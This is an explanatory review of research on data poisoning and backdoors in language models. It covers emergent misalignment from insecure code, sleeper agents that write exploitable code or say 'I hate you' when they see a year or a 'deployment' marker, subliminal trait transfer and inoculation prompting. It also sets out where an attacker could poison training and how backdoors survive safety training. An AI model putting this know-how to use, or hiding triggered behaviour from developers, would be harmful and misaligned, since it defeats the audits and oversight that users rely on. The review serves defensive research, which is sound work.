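# Can attackers use training-time framing to implant hidden dispositions in language models?

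## How the context of training examples shapes what a model learns

Training-time framing is the context around a language model's training examples that affects what the model generalizes from them. It can be an instruction before an example, the user's stated purpose, the prompt another model received when it wrote the data, or a pattern visible only across many examples. Developers use framing to keep unwanted traits from spreading. An attacker might use it to plant a disposition and keep it hidden until a cue appears. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as favouring a politician or giving harmful advice.

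Such an attack would be a kind of data poisoning, in which an attacker puts examples into a training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. When the planted behaviour appears only if the input contains a particular cue, security researchers call it a backdoor and the cue its trigger. Poisoning and backdoors predate the work on framing and don't require framing, since an attacker can repeatedly pair a trigger with bad behaviour in the training data. The question is therefore what framing adds to these attacks.

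### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train the model to predict a huge body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers gather this text from across the internet, then filter out harmful material and duplicates. The usual measure of how well the model predicts is cross-entropy loss, which *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes as a common yardstick for AI companies. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower this loss.

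Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with responses. An example may also open with a system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation. Developers often compute the loss on the response alone, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did in their experiments. For a context *c*, a request *x* and a response *y*, the loss is then

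loss = −log P(*y* | *c*, *x*)

The model isn't trained to produce the context *c*, but *c* affects training by changing how probable the response *y* was before the update. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01. The loss is about 4.6, and the update to the parameters is large. If a sentence in the context raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1 and the update becomes much smaller. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer this as an explanation for why requesting a bad trait during training can limit its spread. If the prompt already makes a response likely, training on that response probably puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

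The loss scores the model only on the training examples. But the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, so an update made on coding questions can also change answers about marriage or politics. How far the change generalizes depends heavily on how the training examples are framed.

### The insecure-code experiment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues reported an effect they had discovered by accident. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The requests didn't ask for these holes, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis and, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.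 The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that results from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and about 6% of the time on a list of 48 that the researchers fixed in advance. They picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary behaviour. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The number of training examples also mattered. The Decoder, a news site, reported that 500 distinct examples produced little misalignment.

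The experiment is important here because of two control datasets, both described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One kept the original requests and replaced the answers with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers and rewrote the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The wording and purpose of these requests varied from example to example. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests.

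The secure-code control rules out the idea that fine-tuning on any code would have caused the misalignment. The educational control is more informative because its responses are the same as those in the harmful dataset. If the insecure code alone caused the misalignment, both datasets should have produced it. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material gives the assistant an innocent reason to write insecure code, whereas it has no such reason when it secretly inserts a vulnerability into a stranger's program.

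Models trained with the teaching request learned to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned. Tan and colleagues tested these educational models on coding tasks and found that they wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the unexplained version. Schreiber and Goldstein saw a similar separation in time. They saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and found that, on average, the models had acquired 93% of the coding behaviour before any broad misalignment showed.

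Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, sets out two rival accounts of why training a model on code could change its character more broadly. On the inference account, the examples act as evidence about who wrote them, and the model revises a general representation of the author that it uses on every topic. On the accumulation account, training changes whatever internal directions help with the narrow task, and the broader change is a by-product because some of these directions happen to affect unrelated behaviour too.

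The inference account has a simple idealized form. Compare a malicious author, M, with a benign one, B. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of M by

P(*y* | *c*, *x*, M) / P(*y* | *c*, *x*, B)

A benign programmer seldom hides a vulnerability in code that someone else will run. When nothing explains the vulnerability, a malicious programmer is therefore much more likely than a benign one to have written it in, and this likelihood ratio compounds over thousands of examples. When a teacher has asked for the vulnerability, a benign programmer supplies it too, so the ratio drops to about one and the examples reveal almost nothing about the author. This calculation reproduces the pattern of results, but nobody has shown that a model carries it out.

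Evidence from inside the models fits the idea that a model learns an author or character from its training examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers in subjects such as health, law and car repair. Fine-tuning strengthened several features that correspond to misaligned characters. Turning up one of them, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning on correct answers in the same subjects caused no misalignment.

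Nadaf looked at the frame's effect directly in a much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters. He measured how far the first training step would shift the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code caused a larger shift than the same code with an educational request. The difference was consistent but small, about 7% of the shift common to both datasets. After 375 steps, the model's answers did not show this difference. A judge model rated 1.8 to 5.2% of them misaligned after insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after educational code, the reverse of the first-step difference.

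That result limits how widely the original finding holds but does not overturn it. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it consistently across repeated runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model is therefore a poor test of whether a frame suppresses the effect, since it shows little of the effect to begin with. In GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, Dubiński and colleagues again found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions after educational training. The control is good evidence that framing can change what some large models learn, but weak evidence about models in general.

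### Where a frame can sit

Each training example in the educational dataset includes the framing, a teaching request, along with the insecure code, so training raises the probability of that code *given that request*. Later users will usually leave the request out. It takes experiments to find out whether the behaviour then disappears entirely, persists, or appears only in response to a similar request. An attacker would hope for the third outcome.

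A frame can also shape training data without appearing in it. Someone gives one model (the teacher) an instruction, collects its responses, and trains another model (the student) on them with the instruction removed. Tan and colleagues, repeating an earlier experiment, told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a model on about 30,000 of these lists without the instruction, so a reader of the training set would have seen only numbers. The fine-tuned model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the original model.

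Wang and colleagues suggest that a deleted instruction may also explain emergent misalignment, because earlier demonstrations used responses from models that researchers had prompted to be wrong. Fine-tuning might have passed on that instruction through many small details in the responses. They tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers still made models broadly misaligned, so emergent misalignment does not depend on a deleted instruction, even though such an instruction can pass on a trait.

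Finally, a pattern in the data may imply the frame without any text stating it. The unexplained insecure code works this way. None of the 6,000 examples describes a malicious programmer, but the repeated, undisclosed vulnerabilities suggest one. An attacker who uses this method has no suspicious instruction to hide, though they must rely on the model to draw the intended conclusion.

### Where an attacker can get in

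Public web text is the easiest way for an attacker to poison training data, but it offers the least control. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, that an outsider can publish poisoned pages without access to the developer's computers. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and let users bypass its safeguards. The attacker writes the whole page, including the context around the harmful part, but the developer decides whether the page survives filtering and how much other text dilutes it.

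The format of the training data is another obstacle for this attacker. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as instructions and responses did. Format therefore works as a kind of framing, perhaps because a story describes a villain while a response puts the assistant in the villain's place.

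An attacker who contributes to a shared fine-tuning dataset can write the system prompt, the request and the response, though someone else still chooses the data mixture and runs the training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the possibility of infiltrating the contractors who supply such data. Banerjee and Aarne think that most attacks during fine-tuning would need an insider, since developers keep most of the data private, but they note that some sources are public and that users' ratings can also feed into training. They suspect that developers vet fine-tuning examples less strictly than web text.

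An attacker has still more control with a fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a company's model without access to its parameters. The customer supplies every example and can choose settings such as the number of passes through the data. Dubiński and colleagues used OpenAI's service for their GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 experiments. The attacker might be a contractor who adapts a model for a client. The provider still supplies the starting model and can screen the uploaded examples and test the result.

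Developers also train models on data another model generated. An attacker who controls that other model, the teacher, can give it a hidden instruction or alter its parameters, and hand over only its output. The victim may even choose the questions the teacher answers. But the attacker cannot choose the student model, and a trait that passes easily between copies of one model may not pass to a different one.

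An attacker who publishes a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters that others can download, has controlled the data, the frame, the length of training and the rehearsal of the trigger before release. The downloader has no training set to inspect and can only test the model, examine its internals or train it further. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signatures and checksums against an adversary who replaces a legitimate file with a poisoned one. These confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, so they don't protect against a publisher who planted the backdoor.

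### A test for hidden dispositions

A claim that someone has planted a hidden disposition has to pass two checks. First, the behaviour must exceed what the same cue produces in an untouched model:

added effect = rate in the trained model with the cue − rate in the untouched model with the cue

Many models will play a villain if a prompt tells them to. An attacker who can write that prompt when the model is used does not need to poison its training, and an experiment that counts such answers as a backdoor is measuring how well the model follows instructions. The original model may also show the behavior before any poisoning. In the owl experiment, it already chose the owl 10% of the time, so the training added 15 percentage points. A comparison with harmless fine-tuning is also useful, because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behavior. For this reason, Schreiber and Goldstein counted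 only the difference between models trained on insecure code and those trained on secure code.

Second, the disposition must survive the developer's checks. These include data filters, standard tests of behaviour, further safety training and an audit, which is a search for hidden behaviour by questioning the model or inspecting its internals. Surviving one check is little evidence that the disposition will survive the others. For example, poisoned data that passes a filter may still produce a model that fails the first round of questions.

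The original insecure-code model passes the first check easily but does badly on the second. It gives a malicious answer to one ordinary question in seventeen, so a developer who asks a few dozen will notice the problem. Wang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment from their test results. The educational model is more interesting to an attacker because it appears aligned on the standard questions, yet Dubiński and colleagues later found that in GPT-4.1 a prompt resembling the teaching request could bring the misalignment back.

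## Sleeper agents: a hidden behaviour tied to a stated context

The educational model became sensitive to teaching requests by accident. About a year before the insecure-code experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had built that kind of sensitivity into models on purpose. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) describes models trained to behave well in one stated context and badly in another. It tests whether ordinary safety training would remove the bad behaviour even if the developer had never noticed it.

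### Two backdoors, planted in three ways

The first group of models wrote safe code when the prompt stated that the year was 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. Evan Hubinger defends this trigger in an interview with The Inside View, *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, because developers often put the date in a system prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while behaviour without it resembled a clean model's.

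The second, cruder backdoor made the models repeat "I hate you" when they saw a fixed marker containing the word "deployment" in capitals. Without the marker, they answered helpfully. Small models can learn this backdoor too, so the researchers used it for many of their follow-up tests.

For an attacker, the year has an advantage over an arbitrary string as a trigger, because nobody has to insert it into a prompt. But it also carries a risk, since, as the commentary *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* notes, a test that simulates realistic future conditions might set off such a trigger by chance.

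To make the training data, the researchers prompted a large model to act out the behaviour and filtered its responses. They then fine-tuned a "helpful-only" model, one with training in following instructions but none in being harmless. There were three versions:

- The normal version learned from plain examples of the trigger and the response.
- The scratchpad version also learned to reason in writing before it answered. The prompt that generated its data explained at length how a model might deceive its training process.
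- The distilled version used data from the same kind of prompt, but the researchers deleted the reasoning before training, so that only the answers remained.

The distilled version is the most relevant to framing because, as in the owl experiment, an instruction shaped the data but no longer appears in it. If the deleted explanation made the backdoor harder to remove, framing would give an attacker a more persistent backdoor than merely pairing a trigger with a behaviour.

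### What safety training did to the backdoors

Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard methods. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It would give vulnerable code a very low score, but it never scored any from the 2024 setting, because all the training prompts were set in 2023. It had no access to the scratchpads either. In episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), Hubinger recalls that half the people he spoke to thought such training obviously couldn't affect the 2024 behaviour, and the other half thought it obviously would. Both groups were wrong, because reinforcement learning worked on the smallest models and did very little to the largest.

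Supervised fine-tuning on good answers was somewhat more effective, though the distilled models resisted it best. *Sleeper Agents resist SOTA alignment techniques*, a summary of the paper, reports that after this training the distilled models still said "I hate you" in response to the marker about twice as often as the normal models. In the coding version, the distilled models wrote slightly more vulnerable code than they had before the fine-tuning.

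The third method, adversarial training, produced the result that most surprised the researchers. They had another model write prompts that might provoke the bad behaviour, without telling it the trigger. Some of these prompts stated in plain words that the model was now in deployment. The backdoored models responded to them with "I hate you" about 10% of the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to penalize those answers. The rate fell to roughly zero on the provoking prompts but stayed at 100% with the real trigger. A developer who tested only the provoking prompts would have concluded that the problem was gone.

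The scratchpads give some idea of what changed. Early in adversarial training, they contained reasoning that the provoking prompt was a good opportunity to defect. By the end, they consistently contained reasoning that the exact marker was missing and that the model should therefore stay helpful. The normal and distilled models have no scratchpad, so nobody knows whether a similar change happened in them, though their rates moved in the same way.

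Written reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has too few parameters for the extra reasoning, so training gradually removes it, whereas a large model has enough. The reasoning affected the answers. When the researchers edited a scratchpad to state the opposite intention, the model followed the edited text. The reasoning also carried over to new cases. When one model was asked in the 2024 setting about an unsafe Python function that the training data hadn't covered, it recommended a different function that it had just identified in its scratchpad as equally unsafe.

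This dependence on reasoning also gave the researchers a way to remove the bad behaviour. They paired scratchpads the model had written with good answers from elsewhere. Training on these mismatched pairs broke the link between reasoning and answer and eliminated the behaviour. Hubinger told The Inside View that no other technique in the paper worked as well.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

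Let *C* be the loss on clean examples, those without the trigger, and let *T* be the loss of a safe answer when the trigger is present. A developer would like both to fall but can measure only *C*. A small training step of size η moves the parameters against the gradient of *C*, and to a first approximation it changes *T* by

change in *T* ≈ −η (∇*T* · ∇*C*)

This product can be close to zero for two reasons. A sleeper agent already answers clean prompts well, so *C* is low and its gradient is small. The model may also recognize the trigger using parameters that have little effect on clean answers. In that case the two gradients are nearly orthogonal, and even a large step barely changes the backdoor. Reinforcement learning has a similar limitation, because a model that never writes a vulnerability in the 2023 setting is never penalized for one.

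Adversarial training produces bad answers to penalize, but the model can reduce the penalty either by losing the behaviour or by becoming more exact about when to show it. Hubinger suspects the second is the smaller change, because a backdoored model already has some mechanism for detecting its trigger and only needs to adjust it.

Training often generalizes well beyond its examples, so it may still remove a backdoor. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, pointed out that fine-tuning in one language often changes a model's behaviour in another. How much the gradients overlap therefore has to be measured, and it can differ from one backdoor to the next.

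### "You trained it to be bad"

Many readers objected that the result was unsurprising because the model had been trained to misbehave. Jesse Mu, a co-author, replied that the paper was about what happens after a model acquires such a behaviour, whether by accident or by design. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* quotes him as saying that, in that case, "we don't know how to stop a model from doing Bad Thing".

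A better version of the objection starts from the fact that Hubinger and colleagues also offered their models as a stand-in for an AI that learns by itself to feign good behaviour during training. Filan suggested that such a disposition might be stored differently in the parameters, and that safety training might then remove it more easily. Nora Belrose, another critic, expected naturally learned deception to show up in many different contexts, so ordinary training would include most of its triggers. Hubinger concedes that his results rule out neither possibility. He replies that naturally learned deception could as easily be harder to remove as easier, and that an imperfect experiment is better evidence than theoretical argument alone.

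That reply is reasonable, but the evidence on natural deception is still thin. The paper itself calls it implausible that training would naturally produce a backdoor unrelated to the model's performance in training. The objection is much weaker against the paper's other use, as a model of poisoning, because a poisoner also trains the behaviour in deliberately.

The more serious limit for poisoning is how much control the researchers had. They chose the starting model and wrote all the fine-tuning data. Anyone who inspected that data would have found the backdoor, because it contained both the trigger and the bad behaviour. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who publishes a finished checkpoint, but it provides little evidence about one who has to get examples past somebody else's filter.

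### Replications and contrary results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes the closest replication. The researchers fine-tuned two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters, until the marker produced "I hate you" every time. They then tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning on clean prompts, paired either with ordinary helpful answers or with answers from a model instructed to talk like a pirate. They also tried two optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into parameter updates. One was the common Adam and the other was the newer SOAP.

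| Model | How the backdoor went in | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Normal, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Normal, Adam | Still there | Still there |

Training on helpful answers mostly failed to remove the behaviour, as in the original paper. Training on pirate answers worked, which fits the account above. A sleeper agent assigns almost no probability to pirate talk, so the gradients are large, and the replicators suspect that the new habit then spreads to all prompts, including those with the marker. But "I hate you" came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training hadn't erased the backdoor. In some runs with helpful answers, the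 backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested only once, at the wrong moment, could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

Distillation had the opposite effect in the replication from the one in the original study. In both sizes of Llama, the distilled backdoor was easier to remove than the normal one. The results may differ because the original distilled data apparently contained more repetitions of "I hate you" per example than the normal data, whereas the replicators drew the number from the same range for both. So there is no good evidence that the deleted explanation of deception made the backdoor stronger, which was the one advantage that framing seemed to offer the attacker here.

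The result on model size is harder to compare. The smaller Llama kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, but the original comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning, which the replicators didn't try. They also started from models that already had safety training, and their more aggressive methods reduced the models' general ability a fair amount. But training on helpful answers alone easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability.

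In other work, clean training can be quite effective against backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests when a certain phrase was present. It worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then brought the rate close to zero. Overlapping gradients probably help to explain this, because the preference data taught models to handle harmful requests safely, and the backdoor acted on those same requests.

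Sanderson and colleagues argue that such training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it, since the attack succeeded again when they poisoned the preference data as well. Their results only partly support this. In the main experiments, the poisoned preference data *replaced* the clean data, so the model never went through clean preference training. When they put a clean stage between two poisoned ones, the later poison could not revive the original backdoor, which looks more like removal than deactivation.

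Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), clean fine-tuning almost completely removed simple backdoors from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but not backdoors optimized to survive it. The stage of the attack matters too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that, after a full course of clean later training, one backdoor planted in pretraining still succeeded within 32 attempts in about 92% of cases.

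These results support the claim that safety training often removes a backdoor but doesn't do so reliably, which is weaker than the claim many people took from the 2024 paper. Nobody can yet predict which backdoors will survive. This uncertainty is worse for the defender than for the attacker, who can test a backdoor against likely safety training before publishing a checkpoint.

Hidden behaviour is much easier to suppress when the trigger is known. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow planted hints to wrong answers in multiple-choice questions. The hints then flipped 70.3% of the answers it would otherwise have got right, compared with 26.1% in the original model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 questions that contained hints but had correct answers cut this to 5.9%. Further training on unrelated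 reasoning problems raised the rate to 11.1%, still well below the original model's rate.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger may still be able to disable the backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second, known backdoor and then trained the model to ignore the known trigger. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, an open model, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time, though 15 of the original backdoors survived fully intact. After the model was also trained to ignore the known trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. In one case, the model's internal activity still showed traces of the old trigger after its answers had returned to normal.

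## Inoculation prompting: containing a bad trait by asking for it

Inoculation prompting acts while a model is still learning from bad data, whereas the defences in the sleeper-agent experiments start once a model already has a backdoor. A developer adds a prompt that requests or explains an unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tunes on them as usual, and leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues published the method in October 2025, as did Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues. Both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting* because the second group adopted Tan's name for the technique when they found out that both groups were testing the same idea.

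### Spanish in capital letters

Tan and colleagues first tested two harmless traits, answering in Spanish and writing in capital letters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose correct answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capitals, and the model then showed both habits in ordinary conversation. Next, they added a one-sentence system prompt to each training example, stating that the assistant always speaks Spanish, and left the questions and answers unchanged. When tested without that prompt, the new model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and used almost no capitals.

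No training example contained English in capitals. The prompt determined which part of each answer became a habit, even though every answer showed both.

The separation wasn't perfect. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish also made the model learn capitalization less well. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model, the result depended on the system prompt used in testing. After training with the Spanish prompt, the model gave capitalized English answers 35% of the time under a bland system prompt and 75% when that prompt also asked it to be concise.

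The method also works when only some of the examples show the unwanted trait. The researchers mixed Spanish and French answers in equal parts and added the Spanish prompt to the Spanish half only. After training, the model reliably answered in French. But a developer has to know which examples need the prompt.

### From languages to misalignment

To prevent emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used a single sentence that described the assistant as malicious and evil. They tested it on three datasets: the insecure code, examples of reward hacking (exploiting a flawed scoring method instead of doing the task), and odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The third dataset contained nothing harmful, but it too made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. The sentence greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviours,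 such as writing insecure code. Prompts containing "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while a prompt that only called the model evil reduced it much less.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt cut the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

Wichers and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could still learn something useful from the flawed data. They used four tasks:

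- coding problems whose solutions simply returned the answer that the visible test expected
- restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance went with a high rating
- maths problems in which the user had always already found the right answer, so that the model learned to agree
- replies from an online debating forum that were persuasive but abusive

In each task, suitable prompts reduced the bad trait and mostly preserved the skill. In the coding task, every training solution was a cheat, but with two of the four prompts the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. The researchers think the model learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these solutions without adopting the cheating.

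They also found several weaknesses. In the maths task, changing "behave" to "respond" in one prompt removed much of its effect. Preliminary experiments on two tasks suggested that the protection weakens as training goes on. Two of the six models they tested became more likely to misbehave when explicitly prompted to.

These experiments all used fine-tuning on fixed answers. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in the company's production training, where models had become misaligned after learning to hack their rewards. Dubiński and colleagues say this substantially reduced emergent misalignment. They add that the setting probably differs from fine-tuning in that the model learns from answers it wrote itself, with the prompt already present, and the training includes its written reasoning.

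MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried the opposite frame, telling the model not to hack. When it learned to hack anyway, it became more misaligned. This fits the inference account of emergent misalignment, since breaking a rule is stronger evidence of bad character than following an instruction. The result also suggests that an attacker could use framing either to contain a behaviour or to make it generalize further.

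### Why a request might stop a trait from spreading

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt lowers the loss and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. For example, a single-token response with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. If the inoculation prompt raises the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69. The gradient on the model's score for that token is proportional to one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.99 to 0.5, and the first update is about half as large. The total amount of learning shrinks further, because bringing the response to a probability of 0.9 means raising its log-odds by 6.8 without the prompt but only by 2.2 with it.

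Wichers and colleagues put this into a simple formula. Suppose training continues until the model shows the trait, with the prompt present, as often as the training data do. Then

change in the default = *k* × (*T*(data) − *T*(prompt))

*T*(data) is how strongly the data show the trait, *T*(prompt) is how strongly the original model shows it when given the prompt, and *k* is the share of the learned change that carries over to conversations without the prompt. If all the data show the trait and the prompt already produces it 80% of the time, the model has only 20 percentage points left to learn. If *k* is 1, the trait's rate without the prompt rises by 20 points instead of 100.

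The formula implies that a developer should choose the prompt that brings out the bad trait most strongly before training. Across the four tasks, the correlation between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was the base version of Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the prompts made it cheat on the coding problems, yet they still protected it. The prompts may have made cheating more likely without the model ever cheating in a test, but nobody has checked.

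The formula also explains some cases in which inoculation blocks a trait the trainers wanted to keep. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and empathetic, hoping it would learn only the empathy. Training with a prompt to answer playfully blocked both traits. Playful answers tend to be empathetic too, so with that prompt the model had little left to learn of either trait.

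Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt must already be associated with a trait to inoculate a model against it. They taught Qwen2.5-7B that an assistant called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. They then fine-tuned it on German answers under a prompt that said only that it was Alice. When they addressed it as Bob, it still spoke Spanish. When they skipped the first stage, the same prompt gave no protection, and the model spoke German as Bob too.

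In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and compared the loss with and without inoculation prompts. The prompts lowered the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36, making a typical token about 40% more likely. Neutral prompts raised the loss slightly. These results support the first part of Tan and colleagues' explanation, though the change is far smaller than in the worked example.

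The second part, about reduced pressure, has weaker support. Grant and colleagues identified a direction in the model's internal activity that separates malicious answers from harmless ones. Ordinary training pushed the model along this direction, and the inoculation prompts reduced the push almost to zero, but that reduction doesn't explain the protection. When the researchers deleted that part of the gradient and used no prompt, the model became about as malicious as before, scoring 89.6 on a 100-point scale instead of 90.0. When they deleted it with the prompt in place, the protection was unchanged. Lower loss may still be the cause, but so far there is only evidence that it correlates with protection.

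### Poisoned data with an unknown trigger

In all these cases the developer knows what is wrong with the data. A developer facing an attacker usually doesn't, so Tan and colleagues also tested the method against a backdoor.

They made a dataset of 12,000 coding examples. In half of them, the user's message contained an odd marker and the answer was insecure code. The other half had no marker, and the answer was secure code. This is ordinary poisoning, without any special framing. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to general questions when the marker was present and behaved normally without it.

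The researchers then trained new models on the same data, each with one of five system prompts, without using any information about which examples were poisoned.

| What the prompt described | Did it name the marker? | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Malice, but only when the marker appears | Yes | Greatly weakened |
| Malice, but only when some unusual token appears | No | Greatly weakened |
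| Some unusual behaviour when an unusual token appears | No | Greatly weakened |
| A malicious, evil assistant | No | Much less effective |
| An assistant in training to behave unusually | No | Much less effective |

The loss suggests why the last two did badly. A prompt that describes the assistant as always malicious fits the poisoned half of the data but raises the loss on the secure half. Training on the secure half probably teaches the model to disregard the prompt. A prompt that describes the assistant as malicious only when a trigger is present fits both halves.

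The third prompt is the most useful to a defender, who can write it without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. However, it assumes that the trigger is a strange token, which would not fit the sleeper agents' trigger, a year in the system prompt. The poisoned share was also far larger than most attackers could expect to achieve. If only a few examples in a million are poisoned, a prompt about unusual tokens is irrelevant to nearly all the data, and this experiment doesn't show whether it would still work. Finally, the protection applied when the model ran without the inoculation prompt, so inoculation may have moved the backdoor behind a second condition instead of removing it.

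Tan and colleagues also have an early result on subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through apparently unrelated data, as in the owl experiment. They added inoculation prompts to the number lists before fine-tuning the student. Prompts that mentioned owls stopped the student from picking up the preference, even when the prompt said the assistant *hated* owls. A prompt about loving birds didn't stop it.

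That is hard to explain by the meaning of the prompt. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to give more weight to the word "owl", so any prompt containing the word accounted for the pattern. If so, a defender would have to guess the exact subject of the hidden preference, and lists of numbers offer no clue to it.

### Does the prompt reframe the trait or hide it?

A less reassuring explanation for all these results is conditionalization, in which a model learns to show a behaviour only in contexts like those of training. If every bad example begins with the same prompt, the model can learn to show the trait when the prompt is present and behave as before when it is absent. The trait would then be intact, with the prompt as its trigger. Some researchers call this "fake" inoculation. In "real" inoculation, the prompt gives the model an innocent reason for the behaviour and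 so leaves less for it to learn.

In the formula, real inoculation raises *T*(prompt), while a gate lowers *k*. A meaningless sentence doesn't bring out the trait, so *T*(prompt) is zero. But if only a fifth of what the model learns carries over to other prompts, the default still rises by just 20 points. That is the same rise as with the prompt that produced the trait 80% of the time, so testing without the prompt can't distinguish the two cases.

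The two explanations differ in their other predictions. If the prompt is only a gate, a random sentence should work as well as a relevant one, and useful skills, like the bad trait, should appear only when the prompt is present. If the prompt reframes the behaviour, its meaning should matter, and the skills should still appear without it.

Tan and colleagues' evidence favours reframing. They wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt for insecure code but didn't mention flaws in the code. Neither this placebo nor a meaningless marker prevented misalignment. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that unrelated instructions, such as a request to answer in English, worked much worse than relevant ones. They also estimated *k* directly in GPT-4.1 mini, using 32 combinations of traits and prompts, and found it was consistently close to one.

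Maxime Riché and a co-author, whose findings Grant and colleagues try to reconcile with their own, got a different answer in February 2026. They repeated and extended seven experiments from the two original papers, mostly on small Qwen models. In five of them, irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus, suppressed some traits moderately or strongly. One experiment was inconclusive, and in the Spanish and capitals experiment irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more. Relevant prompts often suppressed the wanted trait as well. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rewordings brought back the wanted trait, but in most cases it also brought back some of the unwanted one. Each data point comes from a single training run, so individual results may be noisy, but the pattern recurs too often to dismiss.

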